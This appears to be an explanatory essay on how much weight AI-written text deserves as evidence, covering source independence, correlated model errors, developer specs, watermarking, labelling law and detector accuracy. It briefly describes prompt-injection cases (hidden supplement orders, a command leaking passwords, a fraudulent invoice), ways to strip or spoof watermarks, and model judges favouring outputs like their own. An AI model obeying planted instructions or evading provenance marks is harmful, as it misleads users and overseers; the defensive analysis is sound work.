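People who favour weighing a text by its independence and its checks hold that AI authorship matters only as evidence of how the text was produced and checked. A model that wrote a page about ibuprofen, for example, may have written from memory, reworded a hospital leaflet, or drafted a text that a pharmacist then corrected. On this view, a reader who already knows which of these happened can ignore the fact that a model wrote the page.

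The most useful facts about a text are which system wrote it, which sources it drew on, who checked it, and whether it rests on evidence the reader already has. The first three are part of the text's provenance, meaning where it came from and through which steps. For example, if a hospital publishes its advice only in Finnish, a chatbot that has never seen the advice should learn a lot from a model's accurate English translation. It should then learn almost nothing from a second, equally accurate translation, even if a person wrote it.

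### What a second and third source add

The invented figures from the ibuprofen example show how much independence matters. As before, the odds that the combination is risky start at 1 to 1. To keep authorship from affecting the result, we assume that pages written by people and by AI are both right 80% of the time, which gives each page a likelihood ratio of 4.

Two sources are independent if, once we know whether a claim is true, what one source says about it doesn't help us predict what the other says. Independent sources can still agree often if both are accurate, but they make the same mistake only as often as expected by chance.

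If three independent sources all warn of the risk, the likelihood ratio is

0.8³ ÷ 0.2³ = 0.512 ÷ 0.008 = 64

If the three sources are independent, the odds are 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. If two of them copied the third, all three warn whenever the original does, so the likelihood ratio stays at 4 and the probability is 80%.

Readers seldom know which of these cases they are in. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all three pages have one origin, and that otherwise they are independent. The chance of seeing three warnings is then:

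- if the risk is real, (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.512) = 0.656
- if it isn't, (0.5 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.008) = 0.104

The ratio is 0.656 ÷ 0.104, about 6.3, so the probability that the warnings are true is 86%, much closer to the 80% for copies than to the 98.5% for independent sources. Three copies are all wrong whenever their original is, which is 20% of the time, while three independent sources are almost never all wrong. So if the three warnings are false, they almost certainly share an origin, since that case accounts for 0.1 of the 0.104.

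Even a small chance of a common origin takes away much of the evidence:

| Chance that the three pages share an origin | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the risk is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 | 98.5% |
| 10% | 19.9 | 95.2% |
| 50% | 6.3 | 86.3% |
| 90% | 4.3 | 81.0% |
| 100% | 4 | 80.0% |

Finding more pages that agree doesn't solve the problem. With ten pages and the same 50% starting chance of a single origin, the ratio is about 4.5 and the probability 82%, lower than with three pages. Ten independent sources that are each right 80% of the time would all be right only 11% of the time, so perfect agreement suggests copying and raises the chance of a shared origin from 50% to 90%. The drop in probability depends on the simplifying assumption that the pages either all share an origin or are all independent. Ten real web pages might come from three or four origins, and they would then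 be worth roughly as much as three or four independent sources.

### Repeated text can be accurate and still add little

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. He calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector". These followers would repeat the guru's claim whether it was true or false, so their repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence for the claim, however many of them repeat it.

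A reader who has seen the hospital leaflet and then finds a copy should give the copy a ratio of 1 and stay at 80%. They shouldn't disbelieve the copy and drop below 80%, because it is as accurate as the leaflet. Someone who has never seen the leaflet can give the copy the full ratio of 4.

Discounting by default gives even a lone AI page less weight, whereas the independence view does so only if there is evidence that models get such facts wrong more often. Otherwise, the reduction starts with the second page that makes the same claim, whoever wrote that page, so it isn't strictly a discount.

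A repeated claim adds evidence if someone tested it before repeating it. Suppose a pharmacist checks a leaflet's warnings against clinical data before passing them on, and lets through 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. The pharmacist's approval has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it raises the odds that a warning is true from 4 to 1 (80%) to 12 to 1 (92%), even if the pharmacist's page matches an unchecked copy word for word. An editor who only corrects spelling lets true and false warnings through equally, so the editor's approval leaves the odds at 4 to 1.

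A rule that applied only to AI text would miss claims that people copy from one another, as they did long before language models. In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients who had received opioids. *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) reports 608 later citations of that letter. About 72% used it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 81% didn't mention that the patients had been in hospital. A reader who counted ten of those papers as ten sources would have been counting the same letter ten times.

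### When the text repeats what the model already learned

A model reading a page already has beliefs from its training. If another model trained on much the same web text wrote the page from memory, the page may only repeat the evidence behind those beliefs. Suppose the reading model learned about the drug risk from the hospital leaflet, so its odds start at 4 to 1. If the other model also learned about it from the leaflet, the page should leave those odds unchanged. Treating the page as new evidence would count the leaflet twice and raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%.

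A person who knows nothing about ibuprofen would be right to move from 50% to 80% after reading that page. The right weight therefore depends on the reader, and AI text is more likely to be redundant for a model than for a person. A page by a human author is just as redundant if the model reading it learned from it in training. Rereading can still help, because a model may remember a leaflet only vaguely and the page may give the exact dose. A page that draws on a study published after the model's training ended is new evidence, even if an identical model wrote it.

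A model can't work out this overlap by introspection, but researchers can estimate it by measuring correlated errors, which are mistakes that several sources share because they have a common origin. Shared mistakes are better evidence of overlap than shared correct answers, because two models may both be right for unrelated reasons.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time. Errors were more alike when models shared a developer or an architecture, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers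 and architectures differed. A second opinion from a rival company's best model is therefore a weaker check than it would be if the models' errors were independent.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) approaches the problem differently. Two models that are each right 95% of the time will agree on most questions however different their mistakes are. The researchers therefore removed the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

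similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

This version of the measure uses the probabilities that each model gives to the possible answers, not just its final choice. On this measure, models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities increased. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This pattern is related to self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own text.

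The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, which also matters. Suppose the model reading a web page and the model that wrote it are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right 64% of the time, and they would give the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓). When they agreed, they would be right about 98% of the time.

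Now suppose that half of each model's mistakes are on questions that the other also gets wrong. Combined with the measured 60%, this invented figure means that both models would be right 70% of the time and would give the same wrong answer 6% of the time. An answer they agreed on would therefore be right 92% of the time (70 ÷ 76). The page's agreement still raises the reading model's confidence from 80% to 92%, but leaves about four times as much doubt as independent agreement would.

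These measurements may overstate how much error the models share. If a test's answer key is wrong, every model that gives the correct answer appears to make the same mistake. This affects accurate models most because they make few real mistakes. A convincing wrong option can also lead models, and people, to the same mistake even if they learned from different material. Both studies date from 2025, so their exact figures may not hold for the models of late 2026.

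### What developers tell their models about documents and other agents

Anthropic's constitution for Claude says Claude should give weight to instructions from its "principals", who are Anthropic, operators (the businesses and individuals that build products on Claude) and users. Other people and AI agents in a conversation are not principals, and neither are documents or tool results.

Suppose Claude negotiates for a buyer while another agent, possibly another instance of Claude, negotiates for the seller. Claude should be courteous if the other agent is, but it doesn't have to follow that agent's instructions, and it can become suspicious if the agent shows ill intent. Anthropic wants Claude to bring the same values and judgment to AI systems as to humans in the same roles, while staying "sensitive to relevant differences between humans and AIs". Correlated errors are plausibly one of those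 differences. Two instances of the same Claude model have identical weights, so one confirming the other's answer from memory is poor evidence that the answer is right.

Under the constitution, Claude should also be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If a user's message contains text that supposedly comes from the operator, Claude should be wary of trusting that text more than it trusts the user. It can be less wary if the text asks for more caution, because Claude would follow that request even if it came from the user. How much confirmation Claude needs of a text's source therefore depends partly on what could go wrong if the claim is false.

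OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the guidance is now organised around five values, and the chain of command, which settles which instructions apply, comes under one of them, faithfulness to human intent.

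A new part of the Spec, "Consider context carefully", covers files, tool results, memories and earlier conversations. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that a model should not use such material "merely because it is available", but should weigh the benefit against the risk that the material is outdated, open to misreading or unsuited to the audience. The model should also distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and preferences inferred from context must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority.

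Keeping statements apart from inferences also helps a model judge whether its sources are independent. A model might infer from one conversation that a user has high blood pressure and save this as a note. Finding the note a month later does not confirm the inference, but without a record of where the note came from, the model could mistake its own guess for a second source.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the added examples, so those examples teach little about difficult cases. When deciding whether to discount AI-written text, a difficult case would be three fluent pages that agree and may or may not share a source.

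Microsoft's guidance is at an earlier stage. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the company published a 37-page draft code of conduct in September 2026 to guide model development in 2027 and beyond. The draft's central aim is to keep people in meaningful control of very advanced AI. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft AI Code of Conduct Sets Cyberattack Boundaries, Chain of Command*, reports that the draft, too, sets out a chain of command, along with safeguards for agents.

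All three documents describe how models are meant to behave. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and OpenAI, in a line that Cornelißen quotes, says that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic also asks Claude to judge reliability, which is different from independence. Three copies of a careful hospital leaflet are all reliable, but a model that judged them one at a time could still count the same evidence three times.

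### Treating a text as information

OpenAI had already separated information from instructions in its first Model Spec. A passage quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* describes quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as "untrusted data" by default, and requires models to treat any instructions in them as information. The 2024 version gave the platform the most authority, followed by the developer, the user and the tool.

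Treating a text as information means considering what it reveals about the world, and then acting on what the principals want. If a user asks for a two-sentence answer, the chatbot should give one, but if the user adds that ibuprofen is an antibiotic, the chatbot shouldn't believe it. The drug regulator's guidance is far more credible, but the regulator has no authority over the length of the chatbot's answer.

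An order that a model refuses to obey can still be informative. Anthropic asks Claude to consider the fact that an email contains instructions when deciding what to do. Suppose that 1 in 20 manipulative pages contains a hidden order to recommend a brand of supplement, compared with 1 in 1,000 honest pages, a likelihood ratio of 50. If 1 page in 10 is manipulative, finding such an order raises the probability that the page is manipulative from 10% to about 85%. A chatbot that finds one should therefore look for confirmation of the page's medical claims.

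Some instructions are useful because they help carry out what a principal has asked for. If a user asks a coding agent to install a program and the program's manual lists five commands, the agent can run them, because the manual is good evidence of how to install it. The user's request doesn't cover a sixth command that would send the user's passwords to a stranger.

A model that refuses to take orders from documents can still be misled by false claims in them. Cornelißen describes an example from OpenAI's Spec in which an agent pays invoices automatically but asks before paying one with changed bank details. A false claim that a supplier has a new account is enough to redirect the money, even if the invoice contains no hidden instruction. It hardly matters whether a person or a model wrote the invoice. Calling the supplier on a number already on file would be an independent check, but a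 second email from the invoice's sender would not. A false claim can also spread from one report to the next among cooperating agents without anyone giving an improper order.

### When a text's origin is unknown

Critics object that a model rarely knows the facts this approach relies on. A search result seldom shows which model wrote a page, what that model had read, or whether anyone checked the page. The model reading the page can at least guess that AI wrote it, so discounting AI text by default may seem more practical.

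Defenders can reply that the calculation needs only a probability that the three pages share an origin. A chatbot that puts this at 50% can use the ratio of 6.3 without finding out whether they do. Its estimate may be poor, but multiplying 4 × 4 × 4 also relies on an estimate, that the chance of a common origin is zero.

Pages also contain clues about their origins. They may cite the same study, link to one another, or have dates that show which came first. Shared mistakes are particularly helpful, and scholars who edit ancient texts have long used them to work out which manuscripts descend from which. Suppose two pages give the same wrong dose. If 1 in 200 independent pages would contain that error, but 90% of copies would keep it, finding it on the second page gives a likelihood ratio of 180 in favour of copying. If the probability of copying was 50% before, it is now more than 99%.

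AI makes some of these clues harder to find. A person who copied a leaflet by hand often left whole sentences unchanged, but a model can reword it in seconds. The claims usually stay the same, so a chatbot will find more copies by comparing doses, figures and sources than by looking for matching sentences.

A chatbot can also choose what to read next. Three agreeing pages with a 50% chance of a common origin gave odds of about 6.3 to 1, or 86%. If the chatbot then finds the same warning in one source that it knows to be independent, the odds rise to about 25 to 1, or 96%. Seven more pages like the first three would instead have lowered the figure to 82%. The chatbot can look for an independent source without knowing who wrote the pages it already has.

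The objection holds when authorship is almost all that a reader knows. Because models make rewriting so easy, a reader might put the chance of a common origin at 50% for three anonymous AI pages and 10% for three pages signed by different pharmacists. With those invented figures, the same warning would be 86% likely to be true in the first case and 95% in the second. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages are more similar to one another in meaning, which gives some support for such a gap, though pages can be similar without sharing a source. On this view, the gap is a reasonable provisional estimate that the reader should drop after tracing the pages to their sources.

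## Whether a model can tell that a text was written by AI

A model has to recognise AI text before it can discount it. If a page is unlabelled, the evidence could be a watermark in the choice of words, a signed note attached to the file, or the style of the prose. AI companies add watermarks and signed notes deliberately, so these can be good evidence if they survive and the model can check them. Every page has a style, but inferring the author from it involves guesswork.

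### How a watermark gets into the words

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software around the model picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. After "The weather today is cold and", either "gray" or "overcast" would be fine. Watermarking uses this freedom by replacing the usual random numbers with ones that anyone with a secret key can recalculate later.

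According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind developed and uses in its Gemini chatbot. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how the software picks each token:

1. It combines the secret key with the previous four tokens and feeds them to a hash function. The result is a number that looks random but is always the same for the same key and the same four tokens.
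2. From this number, it works out a score of 0 or 1 for each possible token in each round of a tournament.
3. It draws the entrants at random using the model's probabilities, so a likely token usually gets several places.
4. It pairs the entrants. In each pair, the token with the higher score for that round goes through, and a random draw settles ties. The winner of the final becomes the next token in the text.

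Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* gives a small example with three rounds and eight places. The model gives "gray" a probability of 50% and "overcast" 30%, with "gloomy" and "cloudy" sharing the rest. "Gray" gets four places in the draw and "overcast" gets two. Over the three rounds, "gray" scores 1, 0, 1 and "overcast" scores 0, 1, 0. Both words reach the final, where "gray" wins 1 to 0. If the preceding four tokens were different, the scores would be different and "overcast" might win.

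Dathathri and colleagues show that when candidate tokens compete in pairs, each token is chosen as often on average as it would be without a watermark. They also compared ratings for about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not, and found no significant difference. A watermark is therefore not in itself a reason to think a text is worse.

To test a text, a detector needs the key but not the model or the user's question. It recalculates the scores of the tokens that appear in the text and takes their average:

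detection score = sum of all the 0s and 1s ÷ (number of tokens × number of rounds)

The average score is about 0.5 for unmarked text, because the author chose the words without regard to the scores. It is higher for marked text because high-scoring tokens won more of their matches.

### Why length and freedom of choice matter

A simplified case, in which two different words compete for each position in a single round, shows how much text a detector needs. The winner scores 0 only if both words score 0, which happens a quarter of the time, so a marked word scores 1 with probability 0.75, compared with 0.5 for an unmarked word.

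In an unmarked text of 200 words, the average score has a standard deviation, or typical random variation, of 0.5 ÷ √200, about 0.035. The gap between marked and unmarked text is then

(0.75 − 0.5) ÷ 0.035 ≈ 7 standard deviations

If the detector's threshold is high enough that only 1% of unmarked texts exceed it, the detector will still catch practically every marked text.

Now suppose that only one word in ten offers a real choice. The other 180 words score 1 half the time whether or not the text has a watermark, so the average for marked text rises only to 0.525:

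(0.525 − 0.5) ÷ 0.035 ≈ 0.7 standard deviations

With the same threshold, the detector would catch only about 5% of marked texts. The gap grows with the square root of the length, so a text would need 20,000 words for the gap to return to 7 standard deviations.

The real system does better than this because Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, and each round adds some evidence about the same token. Later rounds add less because earlier ones have already narrowed the choice of tokens, and if only one token fits, none of the rounds add any evidence.

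The detection threshold also matters. *TextSeal* (2026), a paper on a competing watermark, also measures SynthID's signal in standard deviations, and warns that a false positive in legal or regulatory use can amount to a wrongful accusation. Dathathri and colleagues offer a version of their detector that returns no verdict when the score is unclear, which keeps errors rare but leaves some texts undecided.

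A watermark can't mark a word that has no alternative. Anthropic's example is the word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", where only "Mathematica" is correct. Most code also leaves little room for a watermark, since a different symbol could break the program, although the comments in it leave more. On the ibuprofen page, the watermark would be in the sentences around the dose, not in the dose itself. A bare table of doses, which might be what the chatbot most needs, could have no detectable mark.

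### What Claude's watermark can and cannot show

A detected watermark means that Claude was probably involved in producing the text, but according to Anthropic, the watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Failing to detect a watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, because another company's model would use a different key and perhaps a different method.

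The strength of the watermark depends on how many of the words Claude chose. If Claude only corrects the grammar on a page written by a pharmacist, it may change too few words for a detector to find the watermark. If Claude translates the page, it chooses every word, so the translation has a full watermark. A detector therefore can't distinguish a faithful translation of the pharmacist's page from a page Claude wrote from memory.

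Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises a similar problem for press officers. If they draft a release themselves and then use Claude to tidy up, translate or format it, the release could be marked as AI text. With tidying up, this would depend on how much Claude changed.

People can also remove the watermark by replacing every word, though light editing probably leaves enough of it to detect. Raschka expects publishers who want to hide their use of Claude to have a second model reword the text, probably an unwatermarked one that runs on their own computers. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarking is hard to enforce on open models, which anyone can download and run.

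Spoofing is another known attack on watermarks. An attacker who can imitate a watermark could add it to a false page to make an AI company look responsible, or to a rival's honest page so that readers discount it. Removal is probably more common, since it takes only a rewrite. Watermarks will therefore tend to survive on text by people who weren't trying to hide anything, so a discount based on watermarks would miss many of the people it was meant for.

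### Who can check for a watermark

A model cannot detect a watermark by reading the text. Software outside the model applies a key when it picks each token, so even Claude would need outside help to detect its own watermark. Raschka points out that ordinary readers can't detect a watermark either, because they don't have the key.

A chatbot could get that help by sending the page to a detection service, but in November and December 2026 few could do so. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes the company's detector as in private preview. Eligible organisations include regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and some businesses that have to check their own output. A developer could run its own detector on everything its chatbot retrieves, but this would find only text from its own models.

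Access to watermark detectors should improve under the European Union's code of practice on marking AI content. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that companies following the code have until February 2, 2027 to make their detectors work together. They could do this through a standard interface that sends each query to the right detector, or a shared detector that a group of companies runs. Detection must in principle be free, although smaller providers may charge unusually heavy users.

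Because watermarks are less reliable in plain text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) allows companies to restrict the detector for such text to verified expert users. If companies apply this strictly, a chatbot reading a suspicious page could not check it, even though a journalist could.

### Signed notes attached to files

Signed metadata avoids the statistics. When Claude produces an image in a supported format, the software attaches a note recording that Claude made or processed the file. The note follows C2PA, an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing programs also use. Signing and checking work roughly like this:

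1. The software calculates a hash of the file's content, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content.
2. It puts the hash in the note and signs the note with a private key that only the company holds.
3. A reader's software uses the company's public key to confirm who signed the note, then recalculates the hash to confirm that the content is still the same.

If both checks succeed, the note is almost certainly genuine, unless someone has stolen the private key. Checking it requires no secret, so any program that supports C2PA can do it. The signature shows only that the company stands by its account of how the file was made, not that the content is accurate.

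The note is easy to lose because it is separate from the content. Anthropic warns that converting a file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can remove it. A missing note is therefore weak evidence of where a file came from.

Plain text can't hold a signed note about its origin. A document file can, but the note is lost when someone copies a paragraph into an email, or when a search tool extracts the words from the document and passes only those to a chatbot. The tool could check the signature first and add the result above the text, which would give the chatbot much better evidence than it could get from the prose. But developers would have to build the tool to do that, and most web pages have no signed note to check.

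### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. The marking must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems, as far as technically feasible. According to the European Commission's overview of the code, these duties began on August 2, 2026 for new systems and December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market.

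The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it as a recognised way to show that they are meeting the law. Anthropic counts around 190 signatories. For images, audio, video and document files, the code generally asks for both signed metadata and a watermark. For plain text it asks only for a watermark, and only above 200 tokens. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) puts this threshold at roughly 150 words and reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, explained it by saying that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. Many of the AI-written product reviews and brief messages that a chatbot reads may therefore have no watermark, even if everyone follows the code.

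Anthropic has extended watermarking to its current Claude models and many older ones. On some older models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Text that a model wrote before it had watermarking remains unmarked, and this includes much of the AI text on the web in August 2026.

The Act separately requires people and organisations that publish AI content to visibly label deepfakes and AI text that informs the public about matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Freshfields explains that publishers relying on this exemption must identify the responsible person and document how they organise reviews, but don't have to record each review.

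That exception applies when an editor vouches for the text, so it fits the argument that AI text deserves less trust because nobody vouches for it. But it also means that a newspaper can lawfully publish a model-written article without a visible label, so a reader who sees no label can't conclude that a person wrote the article.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of AI content and hidden labels in the metadata of files. Online platforms must treat a post as AI-generated if they find the hidden label, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader says so, and as suspected AI content if they find other traces of AI generation. A chatbot could make similar distinctions between stronger and weaker evidence of AI authorship.

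### How accurate detectors are

If a text has no readable watermark or note, a model has only its style to go on. Anthropic gives two examples of habits that detectors might pick up: models often write that something "isn't [X], it's [Y]", and they overuse the word "quietly". Commercial detectors check for many such patterns at once.

Visokay and colleagues tested five detectors before measuring how much of the web is AI text, and used two of them for the main analysis. One, an open model from the company Pangram, learned from labelled examples of human and AI writing. The other, Binoculars, uses a pair of language models to measure how predictable a text's words are.

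To measure false alarms, the researchers ran both detectors on web pages from before 2022, when hardly any text was written by AI. They had set the detectors to flag 1% of human text in a standard test collection, but both wrongly flagged a larger share of the web pages. The table gives each detector's share for English-only pages.

| Pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
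| All English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| .com sites | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .gov sites | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| .edu sites | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| Most central sites | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |

Pangram's open model makes fewer mistakes than Binoculars on university and government sites, but Binoculars does much better on long pages. The open model's false alarms cluster on particular websites, which suggests that menus and other repeated page elements trigger them more than the prose does. Of the pages that combine English with another language, the open model wrongly flagged 28.5% as AI-written, compared with 2.8% for Binoculars.

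Both detectors also miss a lot of AI text. On a collection of English texts, mostly from models of around 2023, each caught about 72%. On texts that people had written together with newer models, the open Pangram model caught 94% and Binoculars only 34%. In languages other than English, the Pangram model caught 36% and Binoculars 15%. Those non-English figures cover only a few languages, and more than half of the non-English pages in the web sample were in languages for which the researchers had no test texts.

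A newer commercial detector, Pangram 4, did much better. It flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022, so false alarms from the best detectors can be very rare, at least on old web pages. It caught 71% of the AI texts in languages other than English, and the published figures imply that it caught about 87% of those in the English collection.

It is less clear how well this result carries over to new pages. People who read AI text every day may start to write more like it. The detector may also have been trained on old web pages, since they are an obvious source of human writing, and a detector can score much higher on texts from a collection used to train it. For example, the open Pangram model would have appeared to catch 90% of English AI text instead of 73% if Visokay and colleagues had included texts from the collection its developer used to train it.

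Even an accurate flag doesn't show how much of a text a model wrote. The researchers knew the AI's share of the words in one set of documents. In that set, Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the documents that were more than three-quarters AI text, while the Pangram detectors flagged at least a quarter of those that were less than one-quarter AI text. A chatbot that assumes a model wrote every flagged text would be wrong about many pages that people wrote with some AI help.

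### Whether detectors are unfair to some writers

The best-known evidence of unfair errors is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as AI text, but they rarely mislabelled essays by American schoolchildren. Many of the detectors flagged predictable text, and people writing in a second language tend to use more common words and simpler sentences.

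Later work suggests that detectors don't have to make this mistake. In *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment*, Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on essays from the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school. The detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers. But exam essays on set questions are much more alike than web pages, so a detector built for them may not work as well elsewhere.

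The newer web figures don't settle whether detectors make more errors on people writing in a second language, because Visokay and colleagues had no information about the writers' first languages. The 28.5% error rate on bilingual pages doesn't settle it either, since a page can count as bilingual just because its menu is in another language. Anyone who uses a detector to discount pages should test it on the people it will affect, since the error rate for a small group can be much higher than the average.

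### Whether models recognise AI text themselves

A chatbot without a detector could still try to judge from the style whether AI wrote a text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models could recognise their own summaries of news articles. GPT-4 could tell its summaries from those of people and two other models about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two weaker models exceeded 90% after training on 500 examples.

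These results show that models can learn to recognise their own writing, but they are weak evidence of how well the chatbots of late 2026 judge an ordinary web page. The models tested are several generations old, and the summaries were all of the same kind. A web page could come from any of dozens of models, and a person may have edited it.

Accuracy of 74% would be a weak basis for a discount. Suppose a chatbot recognised 74% of AI pages and wrongly suspected 26% of human ones. If 24% of all pages were AI text, only 47% of the pages it suspected would be. A chatbot may also confuse AI writing with bad writing, and would then penalise a page twice for the same padded sentences, once because they are poor and once because they seem to come from a model.

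### How likely a flag is to be right

The chance that a flag is right depends on how common AI text is among the pages being tested, as well as on the detector. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 5% of human text. Among 1,000 pages of which 24% are AI text, it will correctly flag 216 of the 240 AI pages and wrongly flag 38 of the 760 human ones:

216 ÷ (216 + 38) ≈ 85%

On the most central sites, where 11.6% of pages are AI text, the same detector would correctly flag about 104 pages per 1,000 and wrongly flag about 44, so only 70% of its flags would be right. On .edu sites, where about 6% of pages are AI text, 54% of its flags would be right.

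Error rates also differ between sites. The open Pangram model wrongly flagged 7.9% of pre-2022 English pages from the most central sites. If it caught 72% of AI text, a flag on a central site would be right only about 54% of the time. On .edu sites, a flag would be right about 68% of the time, even though a smaller share of the text is AI-written, because the model made fewer false alarms there. A chatbot that knew only the detector's average error rate would wrongly trust flags on central sites more than flags on .edu sites.

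A second detector can help a lot if it makes different mistakes. Visokay and colleagues found that their two main detectors both wrongly flagged about 0.3% of human-written English pages, almost exactly the rate expected if their errors were independent. Both caught 58% of AI texts. On central sites, a page flagged by both would have about a 96% chance of being AI text. But requiring two flags misses many more AI pages than requiring one.

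### What a missing mark means

A reader learns very little from finding no watermark. Suppose that 24% of pages are AI text and that a given company's detector can find a mark on one in ten of those. Of 1,000 pages, 24 will have a detectable mark. The remaining 976 include 216 AI pages, or 22%, so not finding the mark lowers the chance of AI authorship by only about two percentage points. A chatbot that can't check for the mark learns nothing, so it shouldn't treat the lack of one as evidence of a human author.

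The lack of a flag can be better evidence than a flag if the detector catches most AI text. With the 90% detector from the earlier calculation, 24 of the 746 unflagged pages, about 3%, are AI text. The evidence is much weaker for pages without English, 17% of which are AI text. If the open Pangram model catches 36% of those AI pages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about 12% of the unflagged pages are still AI text.

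### How an uncertain flag dilutes a discount

In the ibuprofen example, a warning had a likelihood ratio of 4 if a person wrote the page and 2 if an AI did, so the risk was 80% likely in the first case and 67% in the second. If a model is unsure whether an AI wrote the page, its estimate should fall between those two figures.

If a flag is 85% likely to be right, the ratio is about 2.2 and the probability is 69%. If it is 70% likely to be right, the ratio is about 2.4 and the probability is 71%. Both results are fairly close to those under the full discount, so a reasonably accurate detector would justify most of that discount, provided that AI pages are that much less reliable.

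The discount shrinks further if the detector also flags pages that people wrote and a model only edited. Suppose these make up half of the AI pages it flags and are as reliable as any other page by a person. Even if a flag is 85% likely to be right, there is then only a 42.5% chance that a model wrote the page outright. The ratio rises to about 2.9 and the probability to 75%, well over half of the way back to what the reader would believe if a person had written the page unaided. In this example, treating edited pages as if a model wrote them distorts the reader's belief more than the detector's mistakes do.

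## How models now react to a label saying who wrote a text

Models can react to a label saying who wrote a text even if the label is false. Researchers measure this reaction by changing only the label on a text or an answer. In five such experiments from 2025 and 2026, the reaction depended heavily on the task. An AI label made models much less likely to choose a literary passage, barely changed how much they agreed with an opinion, and in one setting made them more likely to follow a wrong answer.

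### Judging literary style

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 of these exercises in Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Thirteen other models and 556 people then chose which version better matched the intended style, such as Cockney or science fiction. As in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the labels were absent, true or swapped. The table shows how often they chose the AI version.

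| Judges and labels | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, original labels | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| Models, "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" | 49.7% | 39.6% | 62.7% |
| Models, "an award-winning AI" and "a human" | 49.5% | 41.0% | 60.6% |
| People, original labels | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |

With the original labels, switching from true labels to false ones moved the models' choices by 34 percentage points and people's by 14. Each of the 13 models shifted more than people did on average.

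The original labels probably overstate the effect of authorship alone. One named Queneau and his translator and the other named GPT-4, so models may have favoured a famous writer. With the plain labels, the shift was 23 points, about a third smaller. Only models judged passages with the plain labels, so it is unclear how much people's shift would have shrunk.

Both passages always had a label, so the results can't separate a penalty for AI from a bonus for humans. But the results don't depend on GPT-4's prose. When 14 models judged passages written by all 14, swapping the labels still moved choices by 26 points. In about a third of these comparisons, the swap changed a model's choice between the same two passages.

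The models' explanations also changed with the labels. Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented words, such as "astrohelicoptering", as proper science fiction when the labels were true, but called them excessive when the labels were swapped. The models gave these explanations after choosing, so the explanations may not reflect how they chose.

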